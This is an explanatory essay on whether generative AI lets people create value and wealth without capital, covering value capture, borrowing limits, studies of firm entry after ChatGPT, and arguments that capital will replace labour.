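# Whether AI lets people create value without capital, and who turns that value into wealth

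## Value, income, wealth and capital: what the terms mean

One person can now use generative AI to write software, draw illustrations, draft advertising and answer customers' questions. This work used to need a paid team, usually funded by a bank or an investor. Economists, investors and AI researchers disagree about who gains when someone can do it alone for the price of a subscription. The gain might go to the person using the tools, to the customers, to the companies that sell the AI, or to people who already own data centres, brands or large audiences.

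Some of the disagreement is about words. "AI lets people create wealth without capital" can mean that people can make useful things cheaply, that they can earn a living from those things, or that they can end up owning something other people would pay for. Someone can do the first without doing the other two.

### Creating value and capturing it

*Value created* is what a product is worth to its buyer minus the cost of the resources used to make and deliver it. If a buyer would pay up to $100 for a copy of an app, and that copy costs $12 to make and deliver, the value created is $88. *Value captured* is the part of that value that a given party keeps. At a price of $30, the buyer captures $70, the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay, which economists call *consumer surplus*. The maker captures the other $18, which is the price minus the $12 cost.

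*Value-Based Business Strategy*, by Brandenburger and Stuart, proposes a way to think about the $100. If someone gave the buyer the app for free and then took away the buyer's money a little at a time, the buyer would at some point be exactly as well off as before getting the app. The total taken by then is the buyer's willingness to pay.

Changing the price changes the split and leaves the total alone:

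| Price | Buyer keeps | Maker keeps | Value created |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | $48 | $88 |
| $30 | $70 | $18 | $88 |
| $20 | $80 | $8 | $88 |
| $12 | $88 | $0 | $88 |

This holds for a buyer who would buy at any of these prices. A cut to $20 might bring in someone who would pay at most $25, and that extra sale creates $13 of value. Lower prices can therefore raise the total value across a market, even though they only change how the value of each copy is divided.

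In everyday speech and much business writing, "value" means only what the maker receives. Powell and Hughes, in *Exploring Value as the Foundation of Value Proposition Design*, object to two well-known definitions from management scholars, one of which measures value by revenue and the other, in effect, by profit. The app's value would be $30 by revenue or $18 by profit, and neither figure includes the buyer's $70. Powell and Hughes separate use value, the benefit someone gets from a thing, from exchange value, the money that changes hands. *Value Creation Versus Value Capture* makes the same distinction and adds that customers judge use value subjectively, while exchange value exists only once a sale takes place.

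How much of the value the maker can keep depends on what else the buyer could get. Brandenburger and Stuart define a firm's "added value" as the total value created with the firm present minus the total the others could create without it. They show that, under certain conditions, a firm cannot capture more than its added value. Suppose a rival sells a similar app that the same buyer values at $90 and that also costs $12 to make. The buyer and the rival could create $78 without the first maker, so the first maker's added value is $10. If the rival is willing to sell at cost, the first maker can charge no more than $22. If the rival's app is just as good, the first maker's added value is zero and the price falls to $12, even though the buyer still values the app at $100.

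If AI cuts the cost of the resources from $12 to $2, the value created rises to $98. A maker who can hold the price at $30 now keeps $28. But if rivals have the same tools and push the price down to $2, the buyer gets the whole $98 and the maker is worse off than before the cost fell.

Airlines give a measured case of firms that created a lot and kept little. Lieberman, Garcia-Castro and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Measuring Value Creation and Appropriation in Firms*, start from the fact that a firm's revenue must equal what it pays out to workers, providers of capital and suppliers:

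pY = wL + rK + mM

Here p is the firm's price and Y its output; w and L are wages and employees; r and K are the rate of return and the capital employed; m and M are the prices and quantities of purchased inputs. Comparing one period with the next, and writing s for each group's share of revenue, gives:

ΔY/Y − sL(ΔL/L) − sK(ΔK/K) − sM(ΔM/M) = sL(Δw/w) + sK(Δr/r) + sM(Δm/m) − Δp/p

The left side is the new value, measured as growth in output beyond growth in inputs. The right side shows who received it: workers through higher wages, owners through higher returns, suppliers through higher prices for what they sell, and customers through lower prices for what they buy. Because the method tracks changes, it doesn't need an estimate of anyone's willingness to pay.

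Applied to seven large US carriers in the 1980s, the method gives an average gain of 8.0 percent of revenue. Customers gained 18.0 percent, more than the airlines created, because employees lost 4.8 percent and fuel suppliers lost 10.3 percent. Between 2000 and 2010, most of the carriers made their largest gains of the three decades, but about half of the total went to firms in the fuel supply chain and little or nothing went to shareholders and employees. The figures treat all passenger miles as equally good, so fitting more seats into a plane counts as a gain even if passengers are less comfortable. That flaw is unlikely to explain the broad pattern of who gained. By contrast, General Motors, which the same researchers also studied, did badly in the 1980s and 1990s because it created little new value in the first place.

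Airlines own a great deal of expensive equipment but still lost most of the gain to their suppliers and customers.

### Income and wealth

*Income* is a flow, money that arrives over a month or a year. It differs slightly from value captured because economists count the maker's own time as a cost. Say that $7 of the app's $12 cost is the maker's time, priced at what the maker could earn elsewhere, and $5 is hosting and AI. After paying the $5, the maker has $25 left from the sale. Of that, $7 replaces a wage the maker could have had anyway, and $18 is value captured. People who report what they earn from a one-person business usually mean something like the $25.

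*Wealth* is a stock: the market value of what a person owns minus what they owe, on a particular day. National accountants call it net worth. The United Nations' *Balance sheet*, a draft chapter of the 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts, values each item as if someone were acquiring it on the day of the valuation. If an item has no market price, accountants estimate one, sometimes from the present value of the benefits they expect the item to bring. *Estimation of Global Wealth Aggregates in WID* (2026), a technical note from the World Inequality Database, calculates wealth the same way, as non-financial assets plus financial assets minus liabilities.

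Income becomes wealth when someone saves it. A person's wealth can also change without any saving, when the price of what they own rises or falls. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October 2026. That loss reduced their shareholders' wealth, regardless of what the companies earned that day.

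For a small maker, the gap between income and wealth can be wide. *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that relays a Wall Street Journal story, describes Troy Johnston of Orlando, who used AI to write an app that helps people get the most from their credit card benefits. The business has no employees and makes a profit of about $3,000 a month, which is income. If Johnston spends all of it, the business adds to his wealth only what a buyer would pay for it, and that would depend partly on how long the profit is likely to last. The article says Johnston worries about how easily someone else could use AI to copy a business like his.

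### Four meanings of capital

The word "capital" is at least as confusing as "value". It can mean the money a person needs to start, or productive things that people have built, such as machines, buildings and software. In writing about AI it often means *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Compute falls under the second meaning, but it is expensive enough that people discuss it separately. Economists also speak of human capital, meaning skill. Unlike the other kinds of capital, skill cannot be sold to someone else. It brings in income but does not count towards wealth as defined above.

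AI can reduce the need for one of these while leaving the need for another unchanged or even increasing it. 凤凰网科技's other main example is Ben Broca, who founded a company in December 2025 to sell AI tools to entrepreneurs. Within months it had 10,000 paying customers and was on course for $10 million in revenue for the year, with Broca as its only worker. Broca says that not hiring a team of software engineers saved millions of dollars in pay. Yet Broca also raised $30 million in capital from investors, and lost money on many customers because Anthropic, a *model supplier* (a company that trains AI models and sells their use), charged by usage for the model that handled their requests.

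Broca was paying to use compute that belonged to somebody else. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, five companies expected to invest up to $828 billion of capital in data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on these investments than their operations brought in. Only some of this equipment serves people making apps at home, but a person who pays for AI by the month is using a small part of a very large stock of capital, along with software that cost a great deal to develop.

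National accounts treat renting computing differently from owning it. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, another draft chapter of the same standard, notes that cloud computing has led users on a large scale to buy services instead of owning equipment and software. A business that buys such services normally records them as a running cost, like electricity, while the servers appear on the supplier's balance sheet. AI systems count as a type of software, and a software licence of less than a year is a service. A licence of more than a year is an asset of the user. For practical reasons, so is a one-year licence that renews automatically. A user can also count as the economic owner of a server in someone else's data centre if the contract is long, gives dedicated access and leaves the operating risk with the user. An ordinary monthly AI subscription meets none of these conditions. When it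 ends, the subscriber keeps whatever they made with it but has no claim on the machines.

Broca later switched to free Chinese *open-weight models*, which anyone may download and run. This removes the model supplier's charge, but the user still has to buy or rent computers to run the models.

"Without capital" can only mean without owning or raising much of it. AI tools still make a real difference by lowering the *capital requirement*, the money someone must have or raise before a business can earn. Powell and Hughes argue that a firm does not need to own resources to create value with them, because value comes from how it combines them; a saw handle is worth nothing without a blade. But they also point out that the supplier of a resource, or the customer, may capture much of the surplus, so renting resources can let a firm make a product without ensuring that it keeps the proceeds.

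### Rent and the ways of capturing value

Economists also use the word "rent" to mean income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. The owner usually earns it because the resource is scarce or protected. The maker of the app would keep selling it for $12 a copy, which covers the bills and the maker's time, so the other $18 is rent. That rent lasts as long as something stops others from selling the same app for less, such as a legal right, a well-known name or a few months' head start.

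The three main ways to capture value are ownership, licensing and platform fees. Whoever owns a product or a company keeps its profit and can sell it. Licensing lets an owner charge other people for using something without giving it up, as a designer does with a drawing and a model supplier does with a model. Platform fees go to the owner of a *platform*, a service through which makers reach buyers and which sets the terms, such as an app store or an advertising network.

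Platforms often take the buyer's payment, deduct their fee and pass on the rest. The United Nations standard records this as two transactions: the maker sells the product to the buyer at the full price, then buys a service from the platform. Suppose the fee on the $30 app is $6 and the service costs the platform $1 to provide. Total resource costs are now $13, so the value created is $87. The buyer still keeps $70, the platform keeps $5, and the maker keeps $12, down from $18. A model supplier's profit comes out of the total in the same way. The maker sees the whole AI bill as a cost, but any part of it above the cost of the supplier's own resources is value that the supplier has captured.

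### Four views of who gains

Four views of who gains when production needs little capital run through the debate:

- AI removes the need for capital, so people with skill and ideas but little money can now make, and profit from, what used to take a funded team.
- Owning capital will matter more than before, because money can increasingly buy machine work in place of human work, and people who live by their work lose bargaining power.
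- Most of the gain goes to users, because makers with the same cheap tools compete until prices fall close to costs.
- The gain goes to the owners of what AI users still need, such as distribution, a brand, a licence or data (economists call these *complementary assets*).

These views overlap. Someone can believe that customers get most of the value and that app stores get most of the rest. The views differ on questions of fact. One is whether people who start with little money earn anything after paying their bills and counting their time. Others are how much model suppliers and platforms take, and whether prices to customers fall as production gets cheaper or someone along the way keeps the saving. Computing may remain a small monthly cost or become a new capital requirement for anyone who wants to compete. Much also depends on whether the law lets a maker own what an AI system helped to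 produce, and on whether the income lasts long enough for anyone to buy the right to it.

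## The view that AI removes the need for capital

A business usually has to spend money before it makes its first sale. Someone starting a software company ten years ago might have needed two programmers, a designer, a lawyer and enough savings to live on for a year. The founder would have had to pay for most of this whether or not anyone bought the product. Economists call these expenses fixed costs, and they make up much of the capital a new business needs.

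People who think AI removes the need for capital expect it to eliminate most of what a founder spends on salaries and fees. If AI writes the code, designs the screens and drafts the contracts, the founder pays a monthly bill for AI instead.

### What a founder no longer has to pay for

Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, interviewed two people who have done something like this. Dana Snyder, a consultant to non-profits with no technical background, used AI coding tools to build a platform in six months that guides charities through setting up a monthly giving programme. Snyder wanted to reach the roughly 93 percent of US non-profits that are too small to afford a human consultant. Snyder is still the company's only full-time employee.

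In four months, Maor Shlomo built Base44, a service that lets people make software by describing it to a chatbot. He set up AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to sort user feedback, look for design faults and test the product. A product manager, a tester and a developer would normally share that work. Base44 launched in February 2025, and by June the website company Wix had bought it for $80 million.

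Agents can also do administrative work. Axios' *Running your AI-first business* (2026) describes a very small firm in which, when a client signs, an agent sends the welcome documents, issues the first invoice and books the first call. The owner designs the process once and then handles only the exceptions.

AI may also make up for a lack of experience. A first-time founder used to need a partner or an adviser who knew how to register a firm, set a price and read a supplier's contract. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI now supplies much of this knowledge, so one person can work like a small team with several skills.

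Shlomo's case is better evidence that AI can replace a team than that it can replace money or experience. Before Base44, he spent seven years building a company of more than 100 people with investors' money. He also told Nolan that he sold Base44 partly because reaching a global market required skill in consumer marketing, which he lacked and Wix had.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known prediction on this side of the debate. Confino (2024), in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, reported that Altman and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person company worth a billion dollars would appear. Altman said such a company "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen."

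Some very small companies reached very high valuations before generative AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. The dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit in 2008 with its founder, Markus Frind, as the only employee, though it had about 75 employees by the time he sold it for $575 million in 2015. Both made consumer software, which one team can build once and supply to millions of people. The investors Confino interviewed expected the first one-person billion-dollar company to be a consumer software company or an online shop, because large corporate customers expect regular service and makers of physical goods need factories and dealers. Dan Sutera, a startup founder, pointed out that some companies may qualify only on a technicality, by paying contractors who don't count as employees. James Currier, a venture capital investor, thought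 a billion-dollar company of three people was more likely than a company of one, partly because people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions.

A billion-dollar company would be an extreme case of a broader claim, that nearly everyone will be able to run a workforce of AI agents. Jason Crawford argued in an essay for Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, that people will move up from doing tasks to managing them, and that the chief executive is only a few steps further up the hierarchy. One reader, restating the argument, gave two reasons why this would make starting a business easier. A founder could take on or drop AI workers at a moment's notice, as software developers already do with rented computers. Founders would also need less skill, because they would no longer have to recruit people, motivate them or keep them working towards the same goal.

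Another reader, an engineer with three earlier startups, had tried it and disagreed. The reader wrote that AI sped up the building but did little to help spot an opportunity or find customers. A marketing method works less well the more people know about it, so widely available advice, including advice from an AI model, has mostly stopped working. People also may not keep the job of managing for long. In *Management is the Near Future*, the blogger jefftk expects people to spend their time directing automated work, but says this prediction is most likely to fail because AI models soon become very good at directing too.

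### Borrowing limits

The claim that lack of money keeps able people out of business is much older than AI. The standard economic version comes from *An Estimated Model of Entrepreneurial Choice under Liquidity Constraints* (Evans and Jovanovic, 1989). A "liquidity constraint" is a limit on how much money a person can get.

In their model each person chooses between a job and a business. Leaving luck aside, a person of ability θ who invests k dollars in a business produces output worth

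θk^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Each dollar invested costs r, which covers the dollar itself and the interest on it. If the person could earn a wage w in a job, the business is the better choice when

θk^α − rk > w

With unlimited credit, wealth would have no place in this decision. Anyone with a high enough θ would borrow the best amount and start. But lenders want borrowers to have something of their own at stake, so Evans and Jovanovic add a limit:

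k ≤ λz

Here z is the founder's own wealth and λ is a multiple of at least 1. The founder can invest at most λ times that wealth.

Suppose λ is 1.5, α is 0.5 and r is 1.10, and a business does best with $60,000 invested. Two people are equally good at running it, and each could earn $55,000 in a job. One has savings of $10,000 and the other $40,000. The last column shows what happens if AI makes each dollar invested as productive as four were before, while prices stay the same.

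| Savings | Most the person can invest | Business income without AI | Business income with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $15,000 | $49,500 | $115,500 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $66,000 | $198,000 |

The person with $10,000 and the person with $40,000 are equally able, but without AI only the second starts a business, while the first stays in their job. AI lets both start one. This example illustrates the view's central claim, which doesn't depend on AI making anyone smarter.

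Supporters of this view less often mention that the table also shows a wider gap between the two founders. The richer founder used to earn $16,500 more than the poorer one, and now earns $82,500 more. Because a dollar buys more than before, the richer founder's extra money is worth more. The result would be different if AI made extra money useless, for instance if a $200 subscription did everything the business needed. Who ends up ahead therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes capital more productive or replaces it, even if it lowers the barrier to entry either way.

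Evans and Jovanovic fitted the model to a long-running US survey of young men. Wealthier men were more likely to go into business. The data did not support the explanation that wealthy people make better entrepreneurs, and Evans and Jovanovic concluded that the borrowing limit was real. They presented this as settling an old disagreement between the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Frank Knight. Schumpeter thought that one person could have the idea while another put up the money, whereas Knight thought that entrepreneurs had to carry most of the risk themselves.

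### Whether money was the barrier

Hurst and Lusardi (2004) challenged this conclusion in *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship*. They found that the chance of starting a business hardly changes with household wealth over most of the range, and rises only among the richest 5 percent.

They also compared industries that are expensive to enter with cheap ones. If lack of money kept people out, wealth should matter more in the expensive industries, but it did not. People who had received an inheritance were more likely to start a business, as the borrowing-limit theory predicts, but so were people who would receive one only later. Money that has not arrived yet can't pay for equipment, so heirs must differ from other people in some other way. A US Federal Reserve paper from the same year, summarised by the innovation-policy group SSTI, measured wealth by home values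 and reached much the same result.

If Hurst and Lusardi are right, most people who never start a business have reasons other than a lack of money. They may have no idea worth pursuing, lack the skill, prefer a steady wage or dislike risk. Few of them would be talented poor people waiting for the cost to fall. AI could still bring people into business by supplying the skill, but that would remove a barrier other than capital.

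*Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship Revisited* challenges their result. It examines people who had lost a job separately from people who had not, and reports that within each group the chance of starting a business generally rises with wealth. People who have lost a job give up less by starting a business. If they also tend to have little money, combining the two groups would raise the rate of business starts among poorer people and hide the rise with wealth.

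Lee (2017), in *On the Relationship between Household Wealth and Entrepreneurship*, observed that many owners of new businesses owe more than they own. Under the limit k ≤ λz, they could not have invested anything. When Lee added a further source of credit to the model of Evans and Jovanovic, the link between wealth and starting a business disappeared. In Lee's account, lack of funds still did considerable damage, but mostly after entry, because poor founders invested less than their businesses could have used, and their businesses stayed small.

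Cheaper production could matter a great deal in that situation, or very little, depending on whether the founder can still put another dollar to good use. Studies of the period after ChatGPT's release provide some evidence on this, and more on whether additional people started businesses.

### More new firms, and smaller ones

Three groups of economists have used a method called difference-in-differences to study the creation of new firms. Each took OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, or the months around it, as the starting point. They then tested whether the number of new firms grew faster in places or industries where AI should be especially useful than in those where it should be less useful. The method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession. But it measures only the gap between the groups, so it cannot show what would have happened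 to the whole country without AI.

Cai and colleagues studied more than 12 million companies registered in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into 166,156 hexagons of about 5 square kilometres and identified the 10,183 with at least one AI patent filed between 2010 and 2019. They took these patents as a sign that people nearby understood the technology. After ChatGPT's release, each of these hexagons gained about five more new firms per quarter than others in the same city. Over eight quarters, that adds up to about 410,000 firms, or 6.0 percent of all new companies in the country.

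Small new firms, with registered capital under 1 million yuan, account for the whole increase. Their number rose by about eight per hexagon per quarter, while the number of larger new firms fell by about three. The rise was greatest in retail, business services and other trades that apply AI, while construction and manufacturing showed little change or a slight fall. Cai and colleagues repeated the test with places strong in non-AI patents and found almost no effect, so the original result is less likely to reflect only lively neighbourhoods.

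The 6 percent figure is less certain than it sounds. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, the estimate of five extra firms fell to between 2.5 and 3.7, which would be about 3 to 4.4 percent of national entry by the same arithmetic. The average hexagon across China also had roughly as many new firms after ChatGPT as before, with more small ones and fewer large ones. The data also exclude China's registered sole traders, who most closely match the one-person business that Altman and Crawford had in mind.

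*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) reports a larger effect for the United States. The researchers ranked industries by the share of their work made up of tasks people were using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for. In a commercial directory of US businesses covering 2020 to 2024, the number of new firms grew over 20 percent more in the top half of the ranking than in the bottom half.

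They also ran the comparison on monthly Census Bureau data on applications for the tax number that US employers need, and found a difference of 3.8 percent. These data are grouped into about 20 broad sectors, which mix industries that can use AI with industries that can't, and this would tend to shrink the estimate. Still, the two numbers are far enough apart that 20 percent is better read as the top of a range than as its middle. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counted startups of the kind that venture capital firms might fund and found an increase of about 6 percent in the more exposed markets.

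Entry seems to have risen by somewhere from a few percent to a fifth in the industries where AI is most useful. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from lower costs. Bena and colleagues searched for evidence of what new companies sell. Of the companies founded in 2023 or later that they could classify, 42.8 percent offered a product built on generative AI. Some of these founders may have entered because they had something new to sell, which could have happened even if starting a company had cost as much as before.

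The new firms have fewer employees. Bena and colleagues estimate that startups in the more exposed categories had nearly 25 percent fewer employees at the end of their first year than they otherwise would have, against an average of 4.6. The proportion with a single employee rose only in those categories. Part of this continues an older trend. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan that year-old companies had seven to nine people fifteen or twenty years ago. He said this fell to three or four just before the current tools arrived, as founders learned to hire outside contractors.

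Employment also fell at existing startups where AI could do more of the work, relative to those where it could do less. Gupta and colleagues followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021 and used each one's mix of jobs to work out how much of its work AI could do. Employment at a startup where AI could do all of the work fell by about 7.5 percent relative to one where AI could do none. At the midpoint of the sample, the fall was about 3 percent. Most of the cuts affected junior staff and people in hands-on roles. The more exposed startups were also more likely to rank near the top for sales, so poor business doesn't seem to explain the cuts. This supports the claim that AI can do the work of early hires, but a 3 percent fall is far too small to show that a founder can run a company alone.

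All of these figures describe earlier tools. The Chinese registrations and the US business directory stop at the end of 2024, the Census applications in April 2025 and the startup staffing records in August 2025. Bena and colleagues also compared ways of using Claude. They found that industries whose tasks suited direct instructions or back-and-forth collaboration gained new firms. They found no clear effect for tasks in which the AI reacted to results from its surroundings with little human guidance, the closest use in their data to a working agent, and suggest this use was too advanced for the period. If agents now do what Axios describes, the effect on the number of new firms in 2026 may be larger than any of these estimates.

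### Who the new founders are

The view is right about opportunity only if the additional founders include people who previously couldn't afford to start a company. The evidence on this is indirect because none of the three groups could see how much money founders had.

Some of the evidence is encouraging for people who can write software but know no investors. Bena and colleagues found that the increase in new firms was larger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital. It was also larger in counties with few workers specialised in the relevant industry. Founders in the exposed industries had slightly less formal education than before, were less likely to have been managers, and mentioned raising money and making deals less often when describing themselves.

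However, the same founders had earned as much in their previous jobs as founders elsewhere, and were no more likely to take a pay cut when they started. They were also more likely than before to come from fast-growing companies. They appear to be well-paid, skilled employees who saw an opportunity, and such people can often save enough to start a small company. Most people who lost work to AI were not among these founders. Gupta and colleagues traced employees who had left exposed startups and found more moves into lower-paid jobs, but no measurable rise in moves to found a company.

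In China, the mix of people starting firms changed in the predicted direction, but only very slightly. New companies in the AI-patent hexagons had 1.4 percent fewer shareholders, or about two fewer per hundred companies, and 0.8 percent fewer executives. Cai and colleagues take the fall in shareholders as a sign that founders needed less money from partners. But the average new company had only 1.5 shareholders to begin with, so there was little pooling of money for AI to replace. The share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years fell by 0.4 percentage points from 27.5 percent. Among small firms it fell more, by about 2.5 points.

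In the same hexagons, people who had already started a company also became less likely to give their next one more registered capital than the last. Part of the growth in small firms therefore comes from people who could have started something bigger and chose not to. This is good evidence that a new business needs less capital than it did, but it does little to show that people without capital are starting them.

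### Whether founders still want investors' money

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 high-growth startups from around the world, so it avoids comparing industries that may differ in other ways. Some startups were randomly assigned to workshops on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, and the rest to workshops on general business practice.

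The startups that saw the AI examples found 44 percent more uses for AI, mostly in developing products and planning strategy. They were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5 percent lower, and their demand for labour did not change. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one of these startups. Without hiring any technical staff, it built a system that sorted contracts, checked compliance and priced bids, and it went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

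The fall of 39.5 percent is the most direct support for the view in these studies. But both groups received the same credits for using AI, the same access to leading models and the same technical training. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post about the experiment, values the package at $25,000. The experiment therefore measures what startups gain from knowing where to use AI when they already have access to it and help paying for it. It can't show what happens when a person with no savings buys a subscription. Eggers also warns that at some lean startups the monthly AI bill approaches the salaries of the workers AI replaced.

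The gains were also uneven, with the largest improvements in revenue and investment at the ninetieth percentile and above. A few very successful startups therefore accounted for much of the average gain, and an ordinary participant should have expected far less than a doubling of revenue. According to *The Mapping Problem*, founders with a technical background gained no more than others. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found that startups whose founders could code cut staff by about 14 percent at full exposure, compared with 3 to 5 percent for founders without a technical background. The training may explain the difference, since everyone in the experiment had it and most founders in the wider economy did not.

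Gupta and colleagues' funding figures seem to conflict with the experiment's results. After ChatGPT's release, the startups most exposed to AI, meaning those that could make most use of it, raised more venture capital. A fully exposed startup became 21 percent more likely to receive a funding round, relative to the average, and its total funds raised grew by about 50 percent. But few startups are close to fully exposed, and at the sample's average exposure of 31 percent, the same estimate implies roughly 15 percent more money.

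Both results can be true. Kim and colleagues measured what founders wanted over a short programme, when a startup that has just found paying customers can put off looking for an investor. Gupta and colleagues measured what startups actually received over nearly three years, and investors favour companies whose sales are growing with fewer staff. Their sample also consists of companies that were already likely to seek venture capital. In the terms of the earlier table, founders could start with less capital and still had profitable uses for more, as one would expect if AI lets founders do more with the same capital but doesn't replace it.

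Investors have adjusted to the lower cost of starting a company. Among venture capital firms that had mainly backed the more exposed markets, the average first investment fell by about 12 percent after ChatGPT's release, while the number of first investments rose by 7 or 8 percent. The total they invested did not change by a statistically significant amount. Founders who wanted to grow quickly still had reason to seek another investment after the first.

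## The view that owning capital will matter more than before

AI seems to let founders start companies with less capital, but it also gives them profitable ways to invest more. People who think that owning capital will matter more than before expect the second effect to be larger, because someone with a lot of money could buy as much machine work as they liked.

### Buying talent with money

Rudolf Laine made this argument in a December 2024 essay called *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do almost any work a person can. Laine had often heard that money won't matter after AGI, and thought this was probably wrong. Laine uses "capital" for both productive things and the money that pays for them. Companies now need people to use most of their capital. As AI improves, a company can spend on data centres instead of hiring staff,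 so capital becomes a general substitute for labour.

Laine thinks talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed and had $4.7 billion in 2000, yet SpaceX became far more successful. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat the well-funded Samuel Langley to powered flight. Venture capitalists pay high prices for shares in tiny companies because they expect a few able people to outdo large organisations. Rich people who want to hire such people struggle to tell who is good and have to outbid everyone else. The best candidates may also care more about their own projects than about pay.

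AI would remove these obstacles. Anyone who could pay for the compute could run another copy of a brilliant AI researcher instead of searching for a second one. Competition between copies would keep the price down. Many human mathematicians would refuse to spend their careers checking dull code, but a company could assign an AI mathematician to it indefinitely.

Money would then buy results more directly, and talented people without money would lose their main way to get ahead. A venture capital fund currently needs founders and has to leave them a large share of their companies. If AI could do the founders' job, the fund could start hundreds of companies without them. Laine expects much the same in science, where AI would make the discoveries. He thinks politics might change least because voters will probably still want humans to represent them.

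Readers of the essay questioned some of its history. One wrote that SpaceX has never had less money than Blue Origin, which would make it a poor example of talent beating wealth. Another pointed out that Google trailed OpenAI and Anthropic despite having more money, data and computing power, and asked why rich companies should start winning reliably. Laine's answer would have to rest on copying, since Google could run a duplicate of an AI even though it could not buy a duplicate of a rival's best researcher. That holds only if the best AI is for sale, because a developer that kept its strongest model to itself would have an advantage that others couldn't buy.

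Laine also worries about governments. Since the industrial revolution, a powerful state has needed educated workers and a prosperous middle class, so it has had selfish reasons to treat people well. A state that gets its income and its army from machines would have fewer such reasons. It might still pay everyone a basic income, but people who could no longer strike or take their skills elsewhere would depend on its goodwill. Laine later wrote that this was meant to be the main point, but that many readers had missed it and concentrated on inequality between people.

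### How easily capital replaces labour

Economists measure what Laine calls substitution with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage by which producers raise capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. If every barber needs exactly one pair of scissors, σ is zero, because a second pair adds nothing however high barbers' wages rise. If a robot can do a barber's whole job, σ is very high.

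The standard way to put this into a model is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight capital has. (When σ is exactly 1 the formula needs a slightly different form.) Suppose that capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, as they would in a competitive market. Then:

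capital's income ÷ labour's income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates. Economists call capital and labour "gross complements" in this case. When σ is above 1, they are "gross substitutes", and capital's share rises as capital accumulates.

If a third of an economy's income goes to owners of capital, capital's income is half of labour's. If capital per worker then grows tenfold, the change in this ratio depends on σ. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and capital's share falls to 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5 percent. With σ at 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises by a factor of √10 to 1.58, and capital's share rises to 1.58 ÷ 2.58, or about 61 percent.

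| Elasticity σ | Output | Income of owners | Income of workers | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 100 | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 143 | 7 | 136 | 5% |
| 1 | 215 | 72 | 144 | 33% |
| 2 | 296 | 181 | 115 | 61% |

Workers earn more than before in every case. Even with σ at 2, their income rises by 72 percent, while the owners' income more than quintuples. Wages can therefore rise while the *labour share*, the part of total income paid to workers, falls. However, the calculation only adds capital, and new technology that changed what the capital could do might still push wages down.

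With σ at 0.5, owners who have ten times as much capital as before earn a fifth of their earlier income from it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, compares this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If one owner digs another well, he gets richer. If all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than when they started, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it.

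### From full automation to extreme inequality

Trammell and Patel begin with the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars or other shocks interrupt it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns, partly because they can afford better managers and have access to more kinds of investment. For example, between 1980 and 2010 the biggest US university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones.

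Concentrated ownership makes incomes very unequal only if the thing owned brings in a lot of income. Two companies grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality. Capital has historically earned between 20 and 40 percent of income in rich countries. Piketty's theory depends on whether that share grows as the rich accumulate more capital, which in turn depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

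Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong that capital had replaced labour easily for centuries, and they have a good deal of evidence. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, as one would expect if labour were the scarce input. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady, whereas each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate if machines could already expand production without more workers. So far, then, wealth accumulation has partly corrected itself by lowering returns and raising wages.

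Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this correction. By "full automation" they mean that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Additional robots would no longer need additional people to operate them, so robots would stay useful as their number grew, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100 percent. Trammell and Patel do not say when this will happen.

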